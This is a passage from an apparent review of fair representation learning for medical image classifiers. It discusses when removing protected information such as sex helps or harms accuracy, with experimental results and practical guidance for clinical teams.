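### When invariance can help

Jones, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks*, argue that removing protected information can't improve accuracy if a model will be used on the same kind of data it was trained on. They divide the image into features caused by the disease, x_d, and features caused by the protected attribute, x_a. A dataset is unbiased, in their terms, if x_a doesn't help to predict the label once x_d is known:

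$$P(Y\mid x_d,x_a)=P(Y\mid x_d)$$

Removing information about sex is "effective" if the new code contains none and ordinary training would have encoded some. It is "harmless" if the new code predicts the disease as well as the full image does. The proof assumes that a well-trained ordinary model encodes only what helps it predict the label. If such a model encodes sex, then sex must help predict the label in the training data. Removing it is harmless only if it no longer helps in the data where the hospital applies the model. Removal can therefore be both effective and harmless only if those data differ from the training data.

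The proof also assumes too strictly that a code without information about sex can't depend on x_a. Sex-adjusted bone density is a counterexample. If it determines the disease, a code containing only this adjusted density loses no information about the disease, even when training and deployment conditions match. This exception doesn't apply if disease rates differ between the sexes and the image reveals sex, because a code independent of sex then necessarily loses some of that information. The broader point still holds in every case, since restricting the code can't improve the best achievable accuracy.

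To test the argument, Jones and colleagues trained 660 models on five datasets of chest X-rays, skin images and retinal photographs, covering 11 combinations of dataset and protected attribute. They compared ordinary training with adversarial removal of the protected attribute. When the training and test data matched, removal left accuracy about the same or made it worse for both groups. This fits the finding from medical benchmarks that no fairness method reliably beats ordinary training.

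They then biased one group's training data and tested on unaltered data. In separate experiments, they blurred half of the ill patients' images, dropped half of the ill patients, or relabelled half of them as healthy. Removal helped the affected group only with blurred images, and only when group membership was clearly visible in them. It helped little against the other two biases, and it did substantial harm when group membership was hard to detect. They suggest that in those images, the features that reveal the group are more tightly entangled with those that reveal the disease.

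Artificial blur may be an unusually easy bias to remove. Some biases, such as late referral, change the disease features themselves. The result for dropped patients also counts against what Jones and colleagues suggested in their earlier paper, that adversarial training might suit unfair differences in prevalence.

Wrong labels for one group, such as women, can do more harm when a model can identify that group, because the model can then learn a separate, wrong rule for them. *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* (Jones and Glocker, 2025) describes an experiment in which 25% of one group's ill patients were relabelled as healthy. Accuracy did not fall significantly when a classifier's AUC for identifying the group was below 0.9, but it generally fell more for the mislabelled group as the AUC rose.

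Removing sex should in theory prevent this. Suppose equal numbers of men and women have clear signs of a disease, and half of the women's diagnoses are missing. A model that recognizes sex estimates these women's risk at 50%, while one that doesn't estimates 75% for both sexes. The benefit was small in practice, possibly because the adversary also removed useful evidence about disease.

### Replies to the objection

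One reply is that real models are not ideal. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that an ordinary model with too little data may rely on sex even when sex is useless, so removing information about sex could be a helpful constraint. They doubt that this matters for large models trained on large datasets, but many medical datasets are small. *Causal Representation Learning with Observational Grouping for CXR Classification* (2025) provides some support for this reply. It found that chest X-ray models trained to be invariant across groups, including sex, consistently beat their baselines within and across datasets.

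Another reply is to remove only the information about sex that remains among patients with the same diagnosis. In *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?*, Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026) compared this with full removal on five tabular datasets and two chest X-ray tasks. They first removed half of the positive examples from one group to widen the difference in base rates. The table shows results for one tabular dataset, Dutch, and one X-ray task, edema (fluid in the lungs). The last column shows how much the groups differ in the gap between average predicted risk and the actual rate.

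| Data and method | AUC for the target | Best probe's AUC for the protected attribute | Equalized odds gap (points) | Calibration gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch, ordinary training | 0.90 | 0.77 | 5 | 22 |
| Dutch, full removal | 0.71 | 0.52 | 31 | 44 |
| Dutch, removal within each label | 0.89 | 0.68 | 3 | 23 |
| Edema, ordinary training | 0.84 | 0.98 | 10 | 1 |
| Edema, full removal | 0.83 | 0.62 | 5 | 10 |
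| Edema, removal within each label | 0.83 | 0.60 | 2 | 7 |

Full removal caused serious damage on the Dutch dataset, as the theory predicts. On the X-rays, it halved the equalized odds gap and barely changed the AUC, but it made the predicted risks less reliable for comparing men with women. Some information about sex also remained. Parikh and colleagues suggest that when removal worked in earlier studies, it may likewise have reduced demographic information without eliminating it. They recommend keeping only as much of this information as accurate, robust and fair prediction requires.

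Removal within each diagnosis also works better when disease rates change. In a separate test on tabular data, Parikh and colleagues increased the difference in base rates after training. The parity gap of the fully invariant model rose from 2 to 19 points, while the equalized odds gap of the other model stayed between 3 and 5. This advantage depends on the disease looking the same within each group as before. Removal within each diagnosis can hide differences in severity as well as in the form of a disease, for example if ill men at a hospital usually have more advanced disease than ill women.

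### What a clinical team needs to know

The team first needs to know why the groups differ, and this requires evidence from outside the training data. A population survey can show whether men really have less osteoporosis or just reach the clinic less often. The team can check referral and scanner records for differences in timing or equipment. To check the labels, the hospital could give bone scans to a random sample of men and women, including those without a diagnosis. Using Jones and colleagues' 2023 framework, the team then asks whether the difference will persist where the model is used, whether a known biological mechanism explains it, and whether a medical ethicist would accept its use. If wrong labels are the cause, Jones and colleagues recommend considering consistent relabelling, since training methods can correct the problem only under strong assumptions.

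The team also needs to know how clearly its images reveal each group. Jones and Glocker report AUCs for sex ranging from 0.64 in retinal photographs to 0.99 in chest X-rays. The team can also compare the codes of men and women with the same diagnosis. *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?* (2025) found that the further apart two groups' codes were in a pretrained model, the more its accuracy depended on how much training data came from each group. If the codes are far apart, collecting more data from the smaller group may help more than removing information.

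Finally, the team has to decide whether doctors can supply the patient's sex when they use the model. FairHICON and FairREAD require it as an input, but a method that uses a re-encoded shared latent does not. If sex is legitimately relevant and available, giving it to the classifier directly is easier to check than relying on whatever information about sex the image contains.

These decisions apply to individual features, but a shared latent can mix several together. In an osteoporosis model, z_m might contain bone density, the outline of the breasts and marks from a scanner used mainly at a women's clinic. Bone density is worth keeping because it is direct evidence of the disease. The breast outline helps mainly by revealing sex, so it is useful only if the difference in disease rates between the sexes is real and will persist. The scanner marks should be removed because they reflect where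 patients went for an X-ray. Labels for disease and sex can't separate these three features, so the team would need more labels, such as bone density measurements and scanner records, to keep one without the others.
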